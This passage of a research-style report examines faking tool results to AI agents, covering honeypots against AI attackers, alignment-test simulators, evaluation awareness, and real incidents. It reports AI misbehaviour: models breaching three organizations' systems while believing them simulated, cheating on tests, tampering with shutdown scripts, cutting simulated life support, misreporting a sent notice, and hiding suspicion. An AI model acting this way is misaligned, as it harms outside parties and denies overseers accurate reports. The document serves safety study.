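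Unlike a stub, a simulator also has information it can leak, including evidence that its replies are fake. Its prompt may contain the record of false claims or an instruction to pretend that a blocked call worked, and the agent's commands go into the same prompt. Imgrund and colleagues warn that instructions hidden in a script could make a simulator reveal its prompt or the terminal history, including secrets since deleted from the real machine.

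### Connecting the simulator to live data

Imgrund and colleagues recommend telling the simulator about the machine's software, load and clock, and letting it look up further details through tool calls. They also suggest fixing random values in advance so the preview and the real run use the same ones. The WebShop result supports this approach, since supplying real search results removed most of the error.

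If the simulator uses live data, the blocked upload again makes a fake success hard to keep consistent, because the document service's real answers won't include the inspection report. The simulator can write a convincing entry for the report, but it also has to recognize every live answer that should include it.

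## Honeypots built to hold attackers, human and AI

A honeypot operator has an easier job than someone who fakes the upload, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy. The operator can invent the whole system, including its files, accounts and history, without having to fit false entries into a client's live records. Operators want intruders to stay, because an intruder exploring a decoy reveals their methods and isn't attacking a real machine. Honeypot research therefore offers evidence on how long a deception can last across many commands.

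### From scripted replies to a real machine

*SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), places honeypots on a scale from low to high interaction. An intruder might log in, save a file, read it back, then download and run a program.

| Type | Source of the replies | Saving and rereading a file | Downloading and running a program |
|---|---|---|---|
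| Low-interaction | Fixed rules and prewritten text | The reread usually fails, because nothing recorded the file | A success message at most |
| Medium-interaction | A simulated system with a few real functions | Works within the session | The download may work, but the program usually won't run |
| High-interaction | A real machine | Works | Works, unless the operator restricts outgoing traffic |

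Cowrie, a popular medium-interaction honeypot, imitates a Unix machine that people log in to remotely. Its fake file system keeps an intruder's changes until the session ends, like the log of claimed writes in the timeout example. It is poor at handling commands and options that its developers didn't script.

A high-interaction honeypot runs a real operating system, which keeps the files, processes and clocks consistent. But an intruder can use a real machine to attack other people. If the operator blocks outgoing traffic to prevent this, the intruder may notice that connections fail where a normal machine would allow them.

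### How scripted honeypots give themselves away

Recognizing a honeypot can take little effort. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes an internet scan by Vetterl and Clayton (2018) that identified 7,605 honeypots of nine kinds, including 1,938 copies of Cowrie, by sending each one a single packet (a small unit of network traffic). The honeypots handled standard network protocols slightly differently from the software they imitated, so they could be recognized before anyone typed a command. About 27% had received no update in the previous 31 months, so many would have remained recognizable even after a fix was published.

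Default settings reveal other honeypots. According to Bridges and colleagues, Morishita and colleagues wrote 20 signatures for the standard replies of open-source honeypots and found more than 19,000 matching systems on the internet.

In 2004, Krawetz described a tool that spammers used to test proxy servers, which forward traffic and so hide where it came from. The tool asked a suspected proxy to connect back to the spammer's own computer. If the proxy reported a successful connection but none arrived, the tool classified it as a honeypot. A fake success reply to the blocked upload has the same weakness, because the evidence that contradicts it is on a machine the operator doesn't control.

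Bridges and colleagues conclude that language models only partly solve these problems. A model can write a varied and plausible success message, but it can't produce the network traffic or the running program that the message describes.

### Letting a language model answer

*LLMHoney* (Malhotra, 2025) describes a honeypot that, like PayPal's simulator, combines a language model with a separate record of state. The honeypot answers common commands from stored replies and sends the rest to the model. It also tracks files, folders and processes, and adds them to the model's prompt. After an intruder creates a file, the prompt for the next command lists it, so the model is less likely to reply that the file doesn't exist.

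Malhotra tested 13 small or older models on 138 Linux commands and compared each reply with the output of a real shell. Most models took two to four seconds to reply. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest similarity scores but hallucinated on 12.9% of the commands. Malhotra scored the replies one at a time, and reports that they stayed consistent with the recorded files and users but gives no figure for this.

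Stored replies can also introduce contradictions. Malhotra gives `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, as an example of a common command. A stored list becomes wrong as soon as the intruder adds a file, unless the program updates it.

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written replies over whole attacks. It used descriptions of 16 web back ends, programs that receive requests from a website or app and store its data. In the basic version, a language model wrote every reply and had access to the full history of requests. The attackers were AI agents with a specific goal, such as deleting a database table. Their instructions allowed them to report a honeypot and leave.

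The five honeypot models received an average of 78.5 requests per interaction, while simple rule-based mocks received 30.7. The agents recognized the rule-based mocks far more often than the model-written honeypots. Their recognition rate for the model-written honeypots averaged 24% across all pairings and was well below 40% in most. The main exception was Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which often identified the model-written honeypots but called real applications honeypots at a similarly high rate.

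The agents often said they were suspicious because of inconsistencies in the interface, replies that conflicted with earlier requests, and slow responses. The median delay ranged from 3.3 to 13.7 seconds, but neither a honeypot model's speed nor its accuracy on ordinary function tests clearly predicted how often agents recognized it.

Vero and colleagues then tried three ways to reduce the model's work, using Gemini 3 Flash as the honeypot and Gemini CLI as the attacker.

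| Version | Recognized as a honeypot | Function tests passed | Average requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sees the full history every time | 38% | 97% | 83 |
| Fixed templates answer some requests | 41% | 96% | 80 |
| Honeypot reuses replies from earlier experiments | 59% | 81% | 77 |
| Model sees the history only when another model judges it necessary | 66% | 61% | 110 |

Reusing replies from other sessions and omitting the session history both made attackers more likely to recognize the honeypot. A reused reply may not match the records the attacker has created in the current session, and a model without the history may contradict its earlier replies.

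The version that agents recognized most often also received the most requests. When Vero and colleagues instructed the honeypot models to convince attackers that the application was secure, the average number of requests rose to 101.9 and recognition rose from 24% to 45%. The number of requests therefore measures how long an agent stays, and an agent may stay without believing what it reads. No attack on these honeypots could really succeed, so some of the extra requests may have been repeated attempts.

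### Storing each invention

A honeypot can avoid many contradictions by using the model only for things that the decoy doesn't contain yet. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, describe a system that does this. Suppose an attacker opens a settings file that the system hasn't written yet:

1. A small language model receives the command, the history and a ledger of everything established so far. It proposes a reply and the facts needed to support it, such as a file, a database server and an account.
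2. Ordinary code checks that the reply fits the command, agrees with the ledger and can be reproduced later.
3. If the proposal passes, the code adds the facts to the ledger and returns the reply. If it fails, the attacker gets an error that introduces no new facts.
4. When the attacker reads or changes the file again, the code works from the ledger without calling the model.

The third step avoids a problem in Trace2Env, which kept a proposed reply even when its code had rejected the matching change. Speed is also less of a problem, since AgentSnare's median reply time was about 0.16 seconds even with 32 attackers at once.

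For the main test, Wang and colleagues took 15 web applications with known security holes from the benchmark CVE-Bench. Agents based on four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, attacked each application three times, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt. The real application stayed reachable throughout. In tests of the interactive decoys, the application also advertised a maintenance login that led to the decoy.

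| Defense | Tool calls spent in the decoy | Success claims that relied on decoy evidence | Attacker–application pairs with a real breach, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29 |
| 13 static traps planted in advance | – | – | 29 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 28.9% | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd, whose model adapts its replies to the attack | 28.4% | 71.4% | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 89.5% | 0 |

The static traps prevented nothing. The agents ignored six because they didn't fit what the agent was trying at the time, and abandoned five after one or two checks. They skipped the other two because they already had a working route into the real application.

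Another experiment tested whether the ledger helped. Attackers breached one of 15 applications when GPT-6 Luna wrote the decoys and ordinary code maintained the state, four when the same model answered each command by itself, and six when there was no defense. The difference between one and four could easily be chance, and the share of calls spent in the decoy differed by only 4.8 percentage points between the two defenses.

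Holding one attacker used about 134,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Wang and colleagues estimate this would cost $0.72 to $3.61 with large commercial models. They avoided the charge by running their four-billion-parameter model on their own graphics card.

Another way to keep a decoy consistent is to base its replies on the real application. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) added a false address to a working web application and had a language model answer requests sent there. The model received the attacker's earlier requests and the application's current state, which limited what it could plausibly invent. Eight attack programs each tried to compromise the real target three times with each of two models. They succeeded in 46 of 48 runs without a defense (95.8%) and in 38 of 48 with AgentTrap (79.2%). Five of the eight additional failures came from two programs running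 the same small model. AgentTrap also included other countermeasures, so the decoy replies may not explain the whole drop.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

AgentSnare and AgentTrap leave the real application open, so they protect it only while the attacker prefers the decoy. Shadow honeypots, which Anagnostakis and colleagues introduced in 2005, remove that choice. A detector sends traffic it judges abnormal to a monitored copy of the protected service. In 2014, Araujo and colleagues combined this idea with software patching. Their honey-patches close a security hole, as ordinary patches do, but hide that the attack failed. They move anyone who tries to exploit the hole into an isolated decoy filled with false information, where the attack appears to have worked.

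If the copy is a working system, this is staged execution for a hostile visitor.

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested this method against AI attackers. Before deployment, two agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 study the application's source code, predict where an attacker will probe, and plan false pages and credentials. During an attack, a router written in ordinary code monitors each visitor. If the visitor touches a decoy or sends a suspicious request to one of the predicted places, the router sends all the visitor's later requests to the copy, which has its own storage and a fake secret.

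The experiment compared having no honeypot, using this static plan, and using an augmented version of it. The augmented plan added extra rules for identifying attackers and a live language model that placed more decoys on the copy as the attack went on. The two attackers were an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source attack framework released in July 2026 that criminals and spies were using in real intrusions by late August.

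| Attacker and tasks | Real breaches, no honeypot | Real breaches, static plan | Real breaches, augmented version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 40 ARTEX tasks in the middle row had no valid run with the static plan, but none of the recorded runs ended in a breach. The static plan accounted for most of the reduction. The live model could have added little, because it started only after the router had moved the attacker. Even the drop from five breaches to one could be due to chance.

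ARTEX's attacks succeeded on the copy in 26 of 60 tasks with the static plan and in 35 with the augmented version. Without a honeypot, ARTEX had breached the real application in 35 tasks.

Static traps did nothing in the AgentSnare test, while a static plan prevented most breaches with Roh and colleagues' router. This is probably because an agent in the AgentSnare test could dismiss a trap and return to the real application, whereas with the router, an agent lost access to the real application after touching a single decoy.

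*Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference with scripted attackers on emulated company networks. Passive decoys delayed many attackers but rarely stopped them. Defenses that reacted, for example by restoring any machine that had contacted a decoy, stopped many attacks.

Singer and colleagues also ran an AI attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in ten trials without decoys and ten with each of three decoy defenses. It stole data in two of the trials without decoys and in none of the 30 with them. Depending on the defense, it directed 88% to 92% of its commands at decoys. Even if the defenses had no effect, both thefts would have fallen in the trials without decoys about 6% of the time by chance. The attacker was also much weaker than those in the 2026 studies.

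The router has to identify an attacker before a harmful request reaches the real application. It usually identified ARTEX early, after a median of five or six requests. But on the original tasks, the plans had predicted the vulnerable part of the program for only 22 of 39 applications. For the other 17, the router depended on the attacker probing somewhere else first. It would also treat an attacker who changed identity as a new visitor.

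The experiment also doesn't show that moving an attacker works better than refusing one, because Roh and colleagues didn't test a router that detected attackers in the same way but returned errors. *Optional Traps* (2026) is designed to make this kind of comparison, testing whether adding decoys to ordinary protections reduces theft further.

### Why agents stay despite the signs

ARTEX sometimes accepted one planted item while rejecting another. It reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and five of those reports also called something else a decoy. In one run, it tried a leaked administrator password, concluded from the failed login that the password was a decoy, and still reported a secret key from the same file. The Claude Opus 4.8 attacker never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The two attackers had different models, tools and instructions, so the cause of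 this difference is unclear.

Attackers can also learn to be suspicious. Cordeiro and colleagues found that giving agents a prompt listing known signs of honeypots raised the rate at which they correctly recognized one from 19% to 97%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on a real service. Agents with and without the list encountered those signs about equally often, so the list mainly changed how they interpreted the evidence. Malhotra suggests that an intruder who receives an odd reply may blame a bug or a missing program. An agent may have little reason to investigate if it has not been told that decoys are likely.

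A list of known signs helps most against honeypots that researchers have already studied. In the AgentSnare experiments, Wang and colleagues ran Cordeiro and colleagues' wary attack program with GPT-5.4. It made 39.6% of its calls in the decoy, compared with 37.7% for an unwarned agent using the same model, and breached no real application. But a smaller share of its success claims relied on decoy evidence (77.6%, compared with 96.5% for the unwarned agent). The warning apparently made the attacker more careful about what it claimed but didn't help it leave the decoy.

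Suspicion also hinders attackers. In an experiment that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, 130 professional security testers attacked a network. Those who knew it might contain decoys made less progress and put in more effort, even when they couldn't tell which machines were fake. A company's own agent might lose time in the same way if it learned that its tools sometimes return false results.

### When the agent belongs to the company

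An intruder has no legitimate task to finish, so a honeypot operator can count the intruder's wasted effort as a gain. In Honeyval, the attacking agents cost on average about 3.5 times as much to run as the honeypots that held them. A company that deceives its own agent pays for both the agent and the deception, while the user waits for work that isn't getting done.

AgentSnare's attackers made 648 claims of success that relied on decoy evidence, each of which misled whoever had sent the attacker. If a company's own agent made such a claim, it would instead mislead one of the company's employees or customers.

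A honeypot also avoids many false alarms because it sits where almost any visit is suspicious. But an agent's blocked calls come in the middle of ordinary work, and the earlier estimate from Anthropic's error rates suggests that most of them could be harmless when real misconduct is rare. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that their router would leave a wrongly flagged user on the copy indefinitely. It never moved their harmless test visitor there in 117 runs, but that visitor only followed links and didn't log in, search or upload anything. If the router misjudged a company's agent, every later edit and upload would go to the copy, and somebody would have to find the legitimate work and transfer it.

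A company's agent may also know the real system well, perhaps because it worked on the same files the day before or its user described them. In one of Perry's networks, a layered set of decoys caused a 49% delay for an attacker that had to explore, but only about a 2.5% delay for one with prior knowledge of the network. The second attacker touched the decoys only after it had taken all the data.

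The company knows more about its agent than a honeypot operator knows about an intruder. Honeypot operators see only the requests and commands that reach the decoy. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) had to build special decoy services to identify which of 15 models was behind an attack, and reached an average accuracy of 90%. A company can look up which model it is running, read the agent's message history and stop the agent at any point.

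## Simulated environments for testing AI models

A company that stops its agent doesn't learn what the agent would have done next. Developers want to know that before they release a model, so they run alignment tests. These tests place the model in an invented situation where it could misbehave and check whether it behaves as intended. For example, a test might give the model access to an oversight log and check whether it deletes entries. In many of these tests, another language model simulates the tools and writes their results, including the reply that confirms a deletion.

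Researchers have measured how convincing current models find these results and recorded what revealed them as fake. Their findings are the closest available evidence on whether a capable agent would believe a long series of invented replies.

### How Petri invents a situation

Petri is an open-source testing tool that Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes. It uses three models: an auditor that runs the test, a target that takes it, and a judge that scores the result. A test, or audit, has four steps:

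1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of the situation and the behavior to look for.
2. The auditor writes the target's system prompt (its standing instructions), defines its tools and sends it messages in the role of the user.
3. When the target calls a tool, the auditor writes a result and sends it back. No tool runs.
4. The judge reads the transcript, which contains all the messages and tool calls, and scores it for problems such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.

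The auditor is therefore a simulator model that also steers the target toward the choice the researcher wants to observe. For example, in a seed that Menon used in a study on the forum LessWrong, the target works on a machine-learning project. After six to eight tool calls, the auditor adds an alert to an ordinary tool result, saying that a script will soon shut the target down so that a newer model can replace it. If the target opens the script, the auditor returns its text. If the target tries to change or delete the script, the auditor has instructions to "let the action succeed and note it".

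This is a fake success, so the auditor has to show the edited script if the target reopens it, and the shutdown shouldn't happen as announced. Like a honeypot operator, the auditor has invented the whole machine, so no real files contradict the fake result. It can also end the audit once the target has made its choice, and it can normally remove a bad reply from the target's history by rolling the conversation back and trying another. An interception layer could roll back safely only if the agent had taken no real action in the meantime.

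### Signs of a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, it will look safer than it is. Anthropic distinguishes two sources of suspicion, following earlier work by Souly and colleagues. Some signs come from the task, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals, and researchers often can't remove them without defeating the purpose of the test. Others come from the environment, such as implausible user behavior, inconsistent tool results and obvious bait. An operator who fakes a reply during real work mainly has to worry about signs from the environment, because the task is real.

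Version 2 of Petri added a realism filter, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that look implausible for rewriting. Only actions that pass reach the target. Anthropic also revised the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places and making opportunities to misbehave less obvious. On Claude models, the filter alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. The judges could count only suspicions that appeared in the transcripts, so unstated suspicion may not have fallen as much.

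As a side effect of the changes, several targets took less initiative. When Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that some had missed or ignored the bait now that mundane material surrounded it.

### Comparing tests with real use

To detect suspicion that a model doesn't mention, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used direct comparisons. A judge model receives two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and decides which is more realistic. Repeating this with many real transcripts gives the realism win rate:

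`realism win rate = comparisons that the audit transcript wins / all comparisons`

A rate of 50% means that the judge does no better than chance, and 0% means that it identifies the audit every time.

Kissane and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cheat by altering a test. In five scenarios, the model had to fix a bug without changing the tests, although no correct code could pass one of them. The researchers ran 50 audits and compared them with real Claude Code sessions. With standard Petri, the audits won 4.6% of the comparisons. When the researchers gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt, the rate rose to 32.8%.

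A separate analysis of one scenario counted the reasons the judge gave when it correctly identified an audit. With the real materials, the judge was much less likely to call the audit "too clean", and it mentioned unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. But it mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had more trouble keeping track of the more complicated environments. An operator who copies real files into a fake environment may face the same trade-off.

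Real materials helped little when the scenario itself looked like a test. Kissane and colleagues supplied real materials in a shutdown scenario similar to Menon's, and the win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the seed alone in more realistic detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and combining the two changes raised it to 19.3%.

### Revising every reply

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, improved the auditor's replies by spending more computation on each one. Their method, critique refinement, uses extra copies of the target model as critics:

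1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next action, such as a user message or a tool result.
2. A copy of the target criticizes each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use. The auditor then revises the draft.
3. A copy of the target compares the old and new versions and keeps the more convincing one. Steps 2 and 3 happen twice for each draft.
4. The four remaining versions compete in pairs until one is left. The target under test sees only that version.

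Counted this way, one auditor turn takes 31 model calls instead of one: 12 for drafts and revisions, eight for criticism and 11 for comparisons.

Their second method, DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), is for coding tests. It runs the target model inside a program that developers use, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, so the system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders match those in real use. DISH intercepts the traffic between the program and the target, which lets the researchers control what the target reads.

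The table gives the realism win rates for each method. The coding scenarios were a separate set, so the two standard columns differ.

| Target | Main scenarios, standard Petri | Main scenarios, critique refinement | Coding scenarios, standard Petri | Coding scenarios, DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
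| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Each target model also judged its own transcripts, so the low rates for Opus 4.8 may mean it is better at recognizing tests, not that its audits were worse. Only the DISH gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. In the coding scenarios, combining DISH with four rounds of critique refinement gave the highest rate for every model, but GPT-5.5's rate was still only 9%.

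Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested whether the money would be better spent on longer ordinary audits. They let a standard auditor run for 235 turns instead of 30 and explore several branches of the conversation. These audits cost 59% to 81% as much as critique refinement, depending on the target, but the researchers estimated that critique refinement would have been cheaper if their software had reused repeated text efficiently. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch of the long audits won 18% of comparisons, while critique refinement won 28% of the same set. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, choosing the best branch brought no clear gain over a standard audit.

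Repeated revision helped more than extra drafts. Revising a single draft 16 times raised the rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 34%, whereas choosing among up to eight unrevised drafts barely changed it. Criticism identifies a flaw for the auditor to remove, which a new draft may still contain.

Revision also moved the audits away from their purpose. A judge's score for how well GPT-5.5's audits followed their seeds fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cause was GPT-5.5's criticism, which referred to the test's specific aim only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. An operator who used this method to fake successes could have a similar problem, because the most realistic reply to a forbidden command is often an error.

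### Everyday tasks in an invented environment

Many test scenarios include unusual opportunities, such as sabotaging a competitor or copying the model to another machine, which can reveal that the scenario is a test. To remove this clue, Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 everyday Claude Code sessions. Each audit started with the first message of a real session, and the auditor simulated the rest. The judge then compared the re-creation with the original, in both orders.

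Critique refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 percentage points across four Claude models, and DISH raised it by 6 to 16 points on three of them. But neither method brought Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to a 20% win rate, and combining the methods didn't reliably help. The tasks were ordinary and the same in both transcripts, so the remaining gap came mainly from the environment.

Re-creations made with critique refinement won 33% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and 27% for Opus 4.8 when the judge compared them with all 50 real sessions instead of only the matching one. Their flaws may be easier to see next to a real example of the same task.

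Other researchers start from recorded sessions, so they have less to invent. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a method that replays a real session and adds a test question at the end. In another method, a new model continues a real conversation from the middle, and its evaluation awareness is close to the level in ordinary traffic. The earlier history is genuine in both methods, but if the model makes a new tool call, the developer still has to run the tool or invent the result.

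### Whether realism changes behavior

Kissane and colleagues reported that more realistic audits didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible test. Ahlqvist and colleagues found more concerning behavior from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash when they used critique refinement, but less from GPT-5.5.

These results don't isolate the effect of believing a situation is real, because critique refinement also changed what happened in the scenarios. In one standard audit, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station. It found that managers had reported false figures to the regulator and eventually sent an outside alert despite an order to stand down. In the refined version, emissions stayed within the permit, nobody told GPT-5.5 to stand down, and it could still reach the plant manager. It raised one alert through the authorized system and left the remaining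 decision to management. GPT-5.5 may have behaved better simply because the refined audit gave it less reason to take drastic action.

The refined audits were also longer and had more tools and procedures, which exposed other problems. In one, Opus 4.8 told a director that a notice had gone to two people, although the model had no email tool and had only written a file.

### Flaws in a programmed simulation

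Developers can avoid many contradictions by using ordinary code to calculate the environment's state, but the environment can still look artificial. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) tested agents that operated the life-support systems of a simulated lunar base in four-hour shifts. A physical model calculated the air, water, power and the crew's condition. Agents in early runs worked out that they were in a simulation, so Habdank repaired the flaws they had noticed.

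| Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|
| All equipment readings were zero on the first shift | Run the base for 24 simulated hours before the agent starts |
| Timestamps counted up from zero | Use realistic calendar dates |
| Two readings in the same shift had the same time | Advance the clock slightly with each tool call |
| The crew had placeholder names | Use the names of living astronauts |
| Sensor names and reporting conventions identified the simulator | Replace the names and hide the conventions |
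| An agent could read files that labeled a message as test material | Restrict the agent to its own workspace |

Habdank also corrected crew members who briefly disappeared from their compartments and displayed units that disagreed with the controls.

Several of these flaws were unrelated to the physics. For example, any agent that took two readings could notice that the clock was frozen. A programmer who builds a simulator to calculate oxygen has little reason to make the clock move, because no calculation depends on it.

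After the repairs, the agents almost stopped mentioning a simulation in their reports. Words such as "simulation" appeared in only three reports across 672 runs, and none of those agents claimed to be in one. Some models also produced a reasoning trace, a record of their working before they answered, and the traces told a different story. Habdank counted the same words in the first six shifts, before the experiment's planted messages began:

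| Model | Runs whose reasoning mentioned a simulation |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 54 of 72 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25 of 74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14 of 69 |
| Grok 4.6 | 11 of 140 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 33 |

The count is rough, because an agent can use these words without doubting that the base is real, or recognize a simulation without using them. The Claude models and GPT-5.6 returned no traces, so they can't be checked in the same way. An operator who read only Grok 4.7's reports would have missed nearly all of these references. A fake success could similarly fail unnoticed if an agent privately concluded that a reply was false but showed no doubt in its messages to the user.

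Mentioning a simulation didn't reliably change what an agent did. When the system prompt presented the planted messages as trusted assignments, all six Grok 4.7 agents cut life support, five of them after mentioning a simulation. When it presented the same messages as coming from a peer, five of six agents mentioned a simulation, and none cut life support.

### How far to trust the realism win rate

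The realism win rate depends partly on the order of the transcripts. Menon compared ten audits with ten real conversations and found that judges favored whichever transcript came second. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, an audit's win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher when it came second than when it came first. With Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Opus labeled one audit "the obvious test scenario" when it came first, but rated it more authentic when it came second.

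Menon then had the judges score each transcript by itself. No audit scored higher than any real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0%. In the paired comparisons, with the order balanced, the rate was 28% to 45% with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. The sample was small and both judges were Claude models. Ahlqvist and colleagues separately found some circular results, in which a judge might prefer one transcript to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

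These problems make the exact percentages less reliable than large differences measured with the same judge and the same real transcripts. The rise from 4.6% to 32.8% is good evidence that real materials helped, but it doesn't mean an agent would believe the environment 32.8% of the time. The judge knows that one of the two transcripts is a test, while a working agent may have no reason to suspect one. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat a judge's ability to identify tests as closer to an upper limit on evaluation awareness, and a target's unprompted remarks as a lower limit.

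Models also mistake real use for a test. When Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate single transcripts, it confidently classified some real Claude Code sessions as tests. When they gave it pairs of real transcripts, it tended to pick conversations with harmful requests as the tests. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias. An agent that says it is in a test may therefore be reacting to the subject of its task, so an operator can't conclude from the remark alone that a fake reply failed to convince it.

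### Real systems mistaken for a test

In 2026, Claude models made this mistake during cybersecurity exercises and harmed real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. The exercises asked the models to retrieve hidden information from a fictional network. Their instructions said that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on.

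The three models interpreted what they found differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** couldn't reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests*, its reasoning in two of four runs acknowledged that the system appeared genuine, but concluded that it must still be part of the exercise.
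- **Claude Mythos 5** at first recognized that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems displayed the year 2026, as Qazinform's *Claude mistakes real internet for simulation, breaches systems of three organizations* reports.
- **An internal research model** eventually decided that the system it had entered had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped. Qazinform notes that this was the most recent of the three models.

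Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the models mostly acted while "holding a false belief about whether the environment was real". Anthropic found no evidence that any of them was pursuing its own goal.

Habdank had added realistic dates to make a simulation look real, but Mythos 5 took a correct date as a sign of a simulation. The model may have expected an earlier year because its training data ended before 2026. If so, copying reality isn't enough to make an environment convincing, because an agent compares what it reads with its own expectations, which may be outdated.

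The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that were involved in the three incidents. Many of the other runs may never have reached a real system, so these figures don't give an error rate for models that do. The first review also missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider automated search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar or worse severity.

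*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) cites a similar account from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute described agents that repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were acting on the real internet.

In these cases, strong evidence from the environment didn't overturn an assumption the model already held. That could help an operator who fakes a success, because an agent that assumes its tool results are real may explain away a contradiction. But an agent that expects simulated results could also explain away real damage.

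The incidents don't show that training on simulated consequences causes this error, because the instructions in the Claude exercises contained the false statement, which could by itself account for the models' belief. A developer could separate the two explanations by running the same exercises in a sealed environment, with and without that statement, on models with different amounts of simulated training. The incidents do show that it's unsafe to rely on a model's belief about where it is. A working network block would have protected the three organizations whatever the models believed.

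## What believable consequences cost over a long task

An operator who fakes a success during real work usually has to keep faking results, because the agent still has a task to finish. Each later step can rely on the faked success, so the operator has to keep all the results consistent with it until the agent stops. A researcher running an alignment test can end it once the model has made its choice.

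### How one fake spreads

In the timeout example, the faked write should affect much more than the settings file.

| Distance from the write | What should reflect a timeout of 60 |
|---|---|
| The file | Its contents, size, modification time and checksum |
| Programs that read the file | The value the service holds in memory, the output of its status command, and the moment it drops a slow connection |
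| Work based on those programs | A test that expects 60 seconds, the test's result, the proxy's 65-second limit, and the commit (saved version) that contains the edit |
| Work based on that work | Every later commit, the checksum of the finished software package, a capacity estimate, and the agent's report to its user |

Later commits belong in the last row because Git computes each commit's identifier partly from the previous commit's identifier. If the agent commits the false edit and then makes 30 unrelated commits, all 31 identifiers depend on that edit. If the operator keeps these commits in a private copy, a colleague who looks up any of them in the shared project will find nothing.

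To list everything that must agree with a faked fact, the operator would start with that fact, add whatever programs or the agent computed from it, then add whatever was computed from those results, and continue until nothing new appeared. The list keeps growing while the agent works, since any command can use an item on it to produce another. The items must also agree with one another. Ten items form 45 pairs, and 50 form 1,225. These are upper limits on the number of pairs to check, since most pairs are unrelated, but a task twice as long can still need more than twice as much checking.

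Some of the affected facts are outside the file system, in the memory of running programs. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that when agents repaired software, each step changed on average about 0.005% of the stored file data but 12.2% of the memory of running programs. A program may keep using a value it loaded from a file even after the file changes. If an operator restores an old file and leaves the program running, the file and the program's memory no longer match.

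### The chance that a fake lasts

Suppose each check has the same probability p of exposing a contradiction, and the checks are independent. Then

`chance of lasting n checks = (1 − p)^n`

The values of p in the table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Chance of exposure per check | Lasts 20 checks | Lasts 100 checks | Lasts 500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
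| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

For a simulator to have a 95% chance of passing 500 checks in a row, its chance of failing any one check, p, can be no higher than about 1 in 9,700. A simulator that seems excellent over a short session may fail far more often than that.

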